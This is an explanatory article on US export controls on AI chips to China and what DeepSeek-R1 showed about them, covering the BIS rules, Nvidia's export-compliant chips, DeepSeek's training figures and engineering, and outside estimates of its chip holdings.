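# What DeepSeek-R1 showed about US export controls on AI chips

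## The chip controls and the dispute that R1 started

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text to generate new text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. In tests of science, mathematics and programming, it matched or came close to o1, the leading model of its type from the American company OpenAI. Some observers had expected Chinese companies to be far behind because the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The release started an argument about whether those restrictions had failed.

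Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before they ship listed goods to certain countries or companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An AI chip, or GPU, is a processor that performs many calculations at the same time. Developers link thousands of these chips to create a model, and need more of them to offer it to the public. Most come from the American company Nvidia. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the think tank CSIS, puts Nvidia's share of the world market at about 90 per cent.

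### The 2022 rule and its revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the controls on 7 October 2022, and the limits on chips took effect two weeks later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS gave military and human rights reasons for them, saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to obtain such computing and further develop AI for uses that ran against US interests. That aim is looser than preventing any Chinese company from building a good language model, which matters when judging whether the controls failed.

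The rule applied to a chip only if it reached both of two limits, one on computing speed and one on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS measured computing speed by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers reaches that limit, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS later named this measure total processing performance (TPP). The limit on interconnect bandwidth was 600 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters most when many chips work on one model, because they have to keep exchanging intermediate results and a slow connection leaves them waiting. BIS reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial, so for a Chinese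 buyer the licence requirement worked much like a ban.

The controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could slow a chip's interconnect, keep its computing speed and continue selling it in China. It did this with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, US officials had assumed that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017.

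BIS closed this route in October 2023, after learning that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The revision dropped the interconnect limit, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, roughly TPP divided by chip area. Without this limit, buyers could have replaced one banned chip with several smaller ones. Splitting a chip into three gives each piece a third of the TPP but the same density, and under the new rule a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Exporters of some weaker chips below these thresholds had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

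Chinese companies had also been buying chips through subsidiaries abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explained that the revision required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The bureau asked the industry for comments on remote access, meaning the rental of computing power from chips in someone else's data centre, but did not restrict it.

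These rules had been in force for 14 months when R1 appeared, but two later additions came too late to have much effect on it. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. On 15 January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the rule as a licensing system for most of the world, intended to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through third countries.

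Four Nvidia chips recur throughout the dispute:

| Chip | What Nvidia cut | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nothing | Until the 2022 controls |
| H100 | Nothing | Never |
| H800 | Interconnect bandwidth of the H100 | Until the October 2023 revision took effect |
| H20 | Computing speed, with high memory bandwidth kept | From its launch after the 2023 revision until April 2025 |

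The H800 and the H20 are weaker than the H100 in different ways. The H800 computes about as fast as the H100, while the H20's computing performance is 6.7 times lower, according to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. The H20 was still the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally import when R1 was released. According to NVIDIA (2025), the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that the H20 would need a licence too. The government then approved H20 sales in August 2025. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

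### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that relied on AI for its trading and had its own data centres. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model that attracted notice mainly for its low cost. DeepSeek put the final training run at about $5.6 million, which leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, says that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Large American companies were by then building clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more.

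Training creates a model by having chips work through a huge body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers. The two stages place different demands on a chip. During inference, a model writes one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip must read back stored data about everything that came before. Zhao and colleagues explain that this step involves little arithmetic compared with the reading, so memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, becomes the main bottleneck. A chip can therefore be poor for training and still good for inference, as the H20 is.

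R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, describes the basic method as fairly simple. A developer takes an ordinary language model, gives it difficult problems in mathematics, science or programming, and rewards it for correct answers. Over many rounds, the model starts to work longer on each problem, check itself and correct its mistakes. DeepSeek started with V3 and trained it this way. It then published the weights, so anyone could download and run R1, and charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1.

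Reasoning models changed the effects of a chip shortage. Their answers improve when more computing power, or compute, is used for each one, so inference now made models more capable as well as costing money. Inference also produces material for training the next model. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* a week after R1's release, estimated that AI companies were already using 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to run models for users before reasoning models arrived.

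### Two opposite lessons

On 27 January, while DeepSeek's app was at the top of the download chart in Apple's US App Store, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost more than $600 billion in market value. Within about a week, commentators had drawn two incompatible conclusions about export controls.

One view was that the controls had backfired. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published by Brookings on 29 January 2025, argued that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that American engineers, with plenty of chips, had less reason to look for. Once China could make its own leading chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods. On this view, the United States should concentrate on its own investment and stop trying to hinder China.

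The other was that the controls had been too weak and too slow, and should be tightened. RAND argued this on 5 February, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for strict enforcement in an essay at the end of January. DeepSeek had used H800s, a chip that the 2022 rule should have stopped and that BIS had since banned. On this view, R1 exposed a gap in an early version of the rules, and the H20 was the next gap to close.

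Both sides accepted that DeepSeek's engineering was real, and neither disputed that it had worked with far fewer chips than its American competitors. They disagreed about what would have happened without the controls. If the H800 was nearly as good as the H100, R1 provides little evidence about whether a properly drafted ban works, but it is also harder to credit the ban with forcing DeepSeek into its discoveries. Those who argue that the controls backfired can still point to the H800's slow interconnect, which DeepSeek's engineers did have to work around, and to the company's limited number of chips.

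The dispute continued into 2026. That April, while Congress was considering further export control bills, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argued that controls on hardware alone would not keep China from developing advanced AI.

### What "failed" could mean

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "did the controls fail?" combines at least five questions. They require different evidence, and the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

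*Did DeepSeek obtain banned chips?* The evidence consists of DeepSeek's own papers, outside estimates of its purchases, and investigations of smuggling. DeepSeek's statements cannot settle the question because, as CSIS points out, admitting that it used H100s would mean admitting to activity that is illegal under US law. The answer also determines what kind of failure is at issue. Smuggled H100s would point to weak enforcement. Legally bought H800s point to a badly drafted rule, which BIS had already corrected, and chips rented abroad point to a practice that the rules did not restrict.

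Benchmark scores and independent tests show that in January 2025 a Chinese company could train a model close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Ball argues that the controls were never likely to stop a single company from reaching a given score, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The compute needed for a given result also keeps falling. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms have halved it roughly every eight months, which over twelve years makes 18 halvings, or a reduction of about 262,000 times. If the trend continues, a company with few chips will eventually match the level that competitors with more chips reached earlier, and the controls can at most delay this.

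*Was DeepSeek slower than it would have been without the controls?* Nobody can observe the answer, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of comparisons of Chinese and American companies' compute, measurements of the gap between their models over time, and testimony from people who do the work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. CSIS adds that leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls, and thinks it possible that China would otherwise have been ahead by 2025. This is conjecture, but it is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats R1 as proof that the controls did nothing. A verdict in January 2025 could also reflect only a small part of the controls' effect. Heim and Huang note that China was still running data centres with chips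 from before the restrictions, and that the real test would come when these needed replacing or expanding.

It is unclear whether the controls limited DeepSeek's ability to serve users and scale up. After R1's release, DeepSeek suffered widespread outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of computing capacity far more likely. Even if CSIS is right, the outages are only modest evidence about the controls, because sudden demand can also overwhelm companies that the controls don't restrict. OpenAI had to limit the use of a new model around the same time because it was short of chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports a warning from an executive at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, that chip shortages could slow the adoption of AI. It also cites press reports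 that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, many of them in badly run data centres. A national shortage is hard to reconcile with so many idle chips, unless those chips belong to companies that don't need them or are in data centres too unreliable to serve a popular model.

*Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?* CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that they clearly accelerated Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which was already under way in 2014, when China adopted a plan to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030. That effort may not produce more chips, because the October 2022 rule restricted the machines that make advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. Chinese manufacturers gain a captive market when Nvidia's products are banned, but have more trouble supplying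 it without the machines. In mid-2025 their output was still small. AI Frontiers quotes the US commerce secretary's estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, would make 200,000 of them that year. China had reportedly imported about a million reduced-performance Nvidia chips legally in 2024.

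## What DeepSeek's own papers and statements show about its chips

DeepSeek has said it trained R1 on H800s, which it could have bought legally before the October 2023 revision. Most of the evidence for this is in its technical papers, which give the length of the main training runs and describe the engineering in detail. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also talked about chip shortages in a 2024 interview and apparently at an investor meeting in 2026.

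### The training figures

R1 is V3 with an extra stage of training, so V3 accounts for most of the computing power behind it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text that the model could handle took another 119,000, and training it to respond well to users took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the training cost at $5.576 million.

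DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. Its 2,048 chips provide 49,152 GPU-hours a day, so the whole run would take about 57 days and pre-training alone about 54. In a later paper on V3's hardware, DeepSeek engineers Zhao and colleagues reported that the cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, processing 14.8 trillion tokens would also take about 54 days.

An outside estimate of the GPU-hours needed to train V3 is close to DeepSeek's own figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to V3 and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes cheaper computing. The result makes DeepSeek's number of GPU-hours believable for a model of V3's size trained on that much text. It doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used, since H100s would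 have needed a similar number of hours.

DeepSeek left earlier research and trial runs out of the $5.576 million, and some of them were large. Before using low-precision arithmetic in V3, the engineers tested it on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The larger model had roughly 230 billion parameters, or weights. Based on Zhao and colleagues' operation counts, training it once would have taken about 110,000 GPU-hours at V3's speed, or 4 per cent of V3's total, and the engineers needed a second run at normal precision for comparison. V3's last training stage also used material from an early model in the R1 series, whose cost isn't in the V3 figures.

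Later in 2025, DeepSeek disclosed how much computing R1's added training took, in supplementary material to the version of the R1 paper published in the journal *Nature*. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s, a quarter as many as for V3. It first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned only from rewards, without example answers to imitate. This took about 198 hours, and training R1 itself took about 80. Creating example answers for R1 used another 5,000 GPU-hours.

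| Training run | H800s | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,048 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 512 | about 101,000 | about $203,000 |
| Example answers for R1 | Not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 | about 41,000 | about $82,000 |
| Total | | about 2,935,000 | about $5,870,000 |

The three R1 rows add up to about 147,000 GPU-hours, which matches the $294,000 in press reports. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds that this was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* mentions only the 80 hours, which would account for less than a third of the $294,000.

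The supplementary material also mentions A100s, which DeepSeek used for preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek's engineers had already described a cluster of 10,000 A100s in a 2024 paper, as the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) points out. CTV News nevertheless presented the supplementary material as the first time the company had acknowledged owning any. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, bought the cluster's chips in 2020, two years before the controls, so they are not evidence of a violation.

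### How the engineers worked around the slow interconnect

DeepSeek's H800s sat in servers of eight. Chips in the same server exchanged data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, while those in different servers used InfiniBand, a type of high-speed network. To comply with the 2022 rule, Nvidia had reduced NVLink's total speed in both directions from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. Zhao and colleagues put the H800's speed in one direction at 200 gigabytes per second, of which about 160 was achievable. InfiniBand provided 50 gigabytes per second per chip, and DeepSeek gave every chip its own network card to make up for some of the lost NVLink speed.

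V3's design saves a lot of calculation but needs a lot of communication. A conventional model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token, in addition to one further expert that processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model from the American company Meta. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives Llama's training time as 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times V3's. The smaller number of operations probably explains most of that difference.

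But the experts don't fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token had to travel to the chips that held its experts, and the results had to travel back. This communication took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had communicated and calculated in turn, they would have spent around half their time waiting.

DeepSeek first reduced the traffic between servers. Its engineers divided the experts into eight groups, one per server, and limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the InfiniBand network once for each server it is sent to, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips within that server. Without the limit, a token whose eight experts were all in different servers would cross InfiniBand eight times. The engineers calculated that a token can use an average of 3.2 experts per server before NVLink becomes the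 bottleneck, because NVLink's 160 gigabytes per second is 3.2 times InfiniBand's 50.

They then arranged for the remaining communication to happen during calculation. Large models usually run as a pipeline. Each chip holds a group of successive layers, and batches of text pass from one group to the next. Chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. DeepSeek's version, DualPipe, feeds in batches from both ends and pairs them up, so that a chip calculates for one batch while it transfers data for another. This requires storing two copies of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues still measured about 2 seconds of idle time in each 20-second training step.

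Moving data also takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's processing units for communication and wrote custom code for them. Programmers usually control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's standard software, but DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of this code in PTX, a lower-level language that gives closer control over the hardware. They did this so that communication would interfere less with the units doing calculations.

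DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits a single calculation across several chips, which must repeatedly combine their results as a token moves through the model. Zhao and colleagues say that the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth made tensor parallelism inefficient. The technique also spreads the memory load, so without it the engineers had to save memory in other ways, such as discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later.

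DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed of calculation, and it halves the data that chips send when they pass tokens to experts. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, and a single very large value can leave too little precision for the others on the same scale. DeepSeek therefore divided the numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scale. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up many 8-bit products, and in one test the error reached nearly 2 per cent. To prevent this, the engineers moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 values. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

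### How well the engineering identifies the chips

Much of this engineering would have been useful on other chips too. The 8-bit arithmetic rules out the A100, which doesn't support it. (The February 2025 paper from the University of Virginia makes this point, but also describes V3 as running mainly on A100s, which contradicts DeepSeek's report.) It doesn't rule out the H100, which handles 8-bit numbers the same way as the H800. The four-server limit doesn't rule out the H100 either. NVLink on the H100 is about nine times as fast as InfiniBand in each direction, compared with four times on the H800, so there would be even more reason to keep traffic inside the server.

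DeepSeek's avoidance of tensor parallelism is better evidence that it used H800s. With H100s, the engineers would have had more than twice the NVLink bandwidth and less reason to accept the extra work. They also based their calculations on the H800's actual speed, including the average of 3.2 experts per server. A company hiding H100s could invent such details, but it would have to design its model around a weakness its chips didn't have. DeepSeek has also published its communication code, so other engineers can check whether it suits the hardware.

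In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 2025), University of Virginia researchers calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, and they found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls. But they could not confirm that it had used those chips, because no one can reliably tell from a finished model what hardware trained it. The most direct test, they wrote, would be to buy the same chips, recreate DeepSeek's code and see whether training ran as fast as the company said. That would be slow and expensive, and it would show only that DeepSeek could have used H800s. The researchers describe the difficulty of verifying which chips were used as a general problem for enforcing export controls.

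The hardware paper also contains DeepSeek's most specific statement about how the controls affected it. Its engineers designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Zhao and colleagues, who include Liang, don't name the policy, though the October 2023 ban on H800 sales is the obvious candidate. They also don't say how many chips DeepSeek would otherwise have bought, and it may never have intended to fill the network. Still, the statement is evidence that the controls kept this cluster smaller than DeepSeek wanted.

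In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues calculated that with one expert per chip and DeepSeek's type of InfiniBand connection, V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second in a single answer. With the GB200 NVL72, a newer Nvidia system that connects 72 chips at much higher speed, the limit would be about 1,200. Both are theoretical limits that real systems fall short of. The difference matters more for a reasoning model like R1 because its answers are so long.

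### What Liang said about chips and money

Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, and had never been money, in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese publication Waves, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he said it had no short-term plans to, and made the remark to explain why a company backed by a wealthy hedge fund didn't need investors. He didn't say how many chips DeepSeek lacked or which projects it had delayed, so the remark is little evidence of how large the effect was. It is more useful for having been made six months before R1, when DeepSeek was not yet at the centre of the dispute over the controls.

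The claim that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power comes from the same interview, but it concerns efficiency, not access to chips. Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best developers elsewhere to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were weaker. He thought less efficient use of data might double that again, to four times as much. Chinese companies could have had this handicap without export controls, but it would make a chip shortage more damaging, because a company that needs four times the computing power gets only a quarter of the benefit from each chip.

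Liang said that DeepSeek was trying to close this gap, and V3 appeared five months later. V3's elevenfold advantage over Llama in GPU-hours doesn't show that DeepSeek had caught up with the most efficient American developers, who publish much less about their training. Liang had said in the interview that Llama's design was about two generations behind the international frontier in efficiency.

An apparent transcript of a 20 May meeting between Liang and investors, which circulated online in July 2026, is more revealing if authentic. The Chinese business site Huxiu published it with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Speech-recognition software had produced the text without distinguishing between speakers, so names and numbers could be wrong. According to the summary in Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series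 chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American companies had. A shorter description on the same page gives 20,000 as the figure for all of China, which is a good reason not to rely on the number.

The transcript's main message has better support. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang quotes minutes of the meeting, seen by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, in which Liang said that resources were the biggest gap between DeepSeek and the United States. According to Huxiu's summary, Liang also blamed the talent gap on a lack of computing power, which gave Chinese researchers fewer chances to run experiments. If he was right, the chip shortage could have indirectly caused part of the inefficiency he described in 2024.

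The transcript also suggests that money had become more of a problem than in 2024. DeepSeek had just raised 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, with Liang contributing 40 per cent, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelled data as American companies. In another answer he said that the bottleneck for such data was time, and that neither money nor chips would speed it up much. These answers don't fit together well, but in both he described something other than chips holding DeepSeek back.

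ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, says that Liang reportedly thought larger Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Taken at face value, this is an admission that DeepSeek could get chips outside the rules. But this is one phrase from an unconfirmed record, and it describes the situation in 2026. It is unclear from the phrase which chips Liang meant, how DeepSeek got them or whether it had any when it trained R1.

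DeepSeek's reaction gives some reason to think the leak was genuine. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended a second funding round days after the remarks spread. ChinaTalk adds that Liang was reportedly furious about the leak. But a company might react the same way to a damaging forgery, and the transcript could be inaccurate even if the meeting took place.

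### What DeepSeek had reason to leave out

The papers describe particular training runs and don't list the chips DeepSeek owned. The V3 and R1 runs add up to about 2.9 million GPU-hours, which would keep 2,048 H800s busy for 60 days. DeepSeek could have done these runs with only those chips and its old A100s, and had most of the year left for research. The published figures would be the same if it had used a small part of a fleet of tens of thousands of chips, which some outside estimates suggest it owned.

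DeepSeek's papers and statements also leave out most of the work between the first experiments and the final runs. DeepSeek said it used A100s for early tests of R1's training method and H800s for the main stages, but it did not say which chips ran the rest of its experiments. The University of Virginia's February paper describes the hardware used across all the experiments as unverified. DeepSeek could have used H100s for some of the unreported work even if every statement about the final runs is true.

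DeepSeek had reasons to hide any H100s and to report a low training cost. Admitting to H100s could have created legal risk and exposed its suppliers, and a low cost was good publicity. DeepSeek would have had to invent a lot of consistent technical detail to lie about the final training runs, but it could have concealed other chips by leaving them out, since a technical paper about one model doesn't need to mention them. The papers are therefore fairly good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, but the lack of any mention of H100s is hardly evidence that it had none.

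The University of Virginia researchers suggested looking for clues outside the model and the papers. A large fleet of chips uses a lot of electricity and needs materials and staff, which are harder to hide than details in a technical report.

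## Outside evidence on how many chips DeepSeek had and how it got them

Evidence about the rest of DeepSeek's hardware comes from analysts, journalists and US officials. The most widely cited estimate is that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, had about 60,000 Nvidia chips of four types in early 2025. They could have bought most of these legally, and the main dispute is over about 10,000 H100s.

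### The A100s bought before the controls

The 10,000 A100s are the best documented of DeepSeek's chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes a cluster, built in 2021, of about 1,250 servers with eight chips each. Some accounts date the purchase to 2020.

*The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang Wenfeng, reported that High-Flyer spent 1 billion yuan on this cluster, after about 200 million on an earlier one with 1,100 chips. Together these make the 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) that CSIS cites from the Financial Times. Liang said trading alone would have needed only a few chips. He wanted a large cluster for research, especially after OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much computing power language models would need. Nothing in the interview suggests he was stockpiling because he expected export controls.

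High-Flyer chose a cheaper version of the A100, which delivered about 83 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's standard servers at 60 per cent of the price. It also gave each server a single network card for its eight chips, while the cluster that later trained V3 had one card per chip. This made the A100s better suited to experiments and smaller models than to a model like V3. They still gave DeepSeek an early start, and RAND suggests that this access to computing power may have helped the company find its efficient methods.

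### How the H800 stayed on sale

The US officials who wrote the October 2022 rule assumed, according to CSIS, that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed within one of the rule's two limits, but Nvidia needed only weeks. It had disclosed in late August 2022 that the A100 would require a licence. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement called the A800 by early November. Nvidia said that production had started in the third quarter, so it began no later than October.

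Nvidia could move so fast because it didn't have to design a new chip. Manufacturing defects are common in advanced chips, so Nvidia builds in spare parts and tiny electrical fuses. Blowing a fuse turns off a faulty component so that the company can still sell the chip. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia used these fuses to slow the A100's interconnect without changing its computing speed. The interconnect fell from 600 gigabytes per second to 400, and the rule covered speeds of 600 or more. Nvidia told Lee that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

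The H800 took slightly more work, because Nvidia made minor changes to the H100's design. Nvidia confirmed the chip in March 2023, as reported in Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. By then the cloud computing divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it.

Both chips were worse than the originals for large training runs. An analyst told Lee that the A800 was a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. But CSIS cites reporting by The Information that the two chips were so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale.

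RAND says the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month of issuing the rule, while former officials told CSIS that the mistake was clear internally by December 2022. Even counting from December, the government took about ten months to ban the A800 and H800. RAND describes BIS as chronically underfunded and understaffed, which may explain part of the delay.

Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023. That total includes chips that few companies used for AI, and CSIS has no separate figure for the A800 and H800. The total still gives an idea of how much Chinese companies could buy while US rules allowed exports of those two chips. DeepSeek's H800s would have been a small part of it.

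### The SemiAnalysis estimate

The most detailed estimate of DeepSeek's fleet comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues said they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated that about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, and said DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. CSIS gives the firm's full breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s.

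CSIS describes the firm's sources as anonymous people in the industry. Patel and colleagues don't explain how they got the number of H100s, which makes it hard to check. Patel had given a similar figure before R1. The introduction to ChinaTalk's translation of Liang's 2024 interview quotes Patel's "best guess" of more than 50,000 Hopper chips.

Some indirect evidence suggests that DeepSeek had a large fleet. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's job advertisements offered researchers unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs, more than the A100 cluster could provide. In 2024, An and colleagues wrote that AI researchers needed clusters of at least tens of thousands of chips. Neither statement is evidence of which chips DeepSeek had, and job advertisements may exaggerate.

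Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, but the amount they said they were confident about was more than $500 million, which is consistent with a total much lower than $1.6 billion.

The estimate also covers all the chips High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared, not just those used to develop R1. The companies kept the shared chips in more than one place and used them for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as training.

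Many people first heard a different version of the estimate. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American AI company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Elon Musk endorsed the claim, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Because the numbers match, Wang seems to have been repeating Patel's guess with "H100" in place of "Hopper", although he may have had another source. Patel and colleagues pointed out that 50,000 Hopper chips were not the same as 50,000 H100s. The mistake made a mostly legal stock of chips appear to be entirely banned and to have about twice the computing power.

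Nvidia rejected the suggestion that DeepSeek had broken the rules, saying on 27 January that its work showed what developers could do with computing power that was "fully export control compliant", as quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*. This is weak evidence about all the chips DeepSeek had, because Nvidia was commenting on how DeepSeek had made its models and had good commercial reasons to deny that restricted chips were reaching China.

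### How much of the computing power was legal

A simple count of chips exaggerates the H20s' importance, because they are much slower than the others. Converting everything to H100-equivalents corrects for this. An H800 counts as one H100, and at RAND's ratio of 6.7 to one, 30,000 H20s count as about 4,480. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H100 at 989 trillion, so each A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100.

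| Chip | Estimated number | H100-equivalents | Share of Hopper computing power | Sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 41% | Never legal |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 41% | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | about 4,480 | 18% | Legal until April 2025 |
| All Hopper chips | 50,000 | about 24,480 | 100% | |
| A100 | 10,000 | about 3,150 | Not a Hopper chip | Legal until the 2022 controls |

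The H100s, which smugglers may have supplied, make up a fifth of the Hopper chips but provide about two fifths of their computing power. Adding the A100s brings the total computing power to about 27,600 H100-equivalents and lowers the H100s' share to 36 per cent. For comparison, CSIS reported in March 2025 that the largest AI cluster, owned by Musk's xAI, had 200,000 H100s.

These shares depend heavily on the number of H100s, which is also the least certain figure:

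| Assumption | Hopper total in H100-equivalents | H100 share |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's estimate | about 24,480 | 41% |
| 5,000 H100s instead of 10,000 | about 19,480 | 26% |
| 1,000 H100s instead of 10,000 | about 15,480 | 6% |
| The 10,000 H100s were really H800s | about 24,480 | 0% |
| No H20s had arrived yet | 20,000 | 50% |
| Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 100% |

If SemiAnalysis's sources mistook H800s for H100s, DeepSeek had just as much computing power but may have acquired all of it legally. Patel and colleagues described at least some of the H20s as orders. If few had arrived by the time DeepSeek was developing R1, the H100s would have made up closer to half of its Hopper computing power.

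The conversion ignores memory bandwidth, so the H20s contributed more to answering users' questions than their 18 per cent share suggests.

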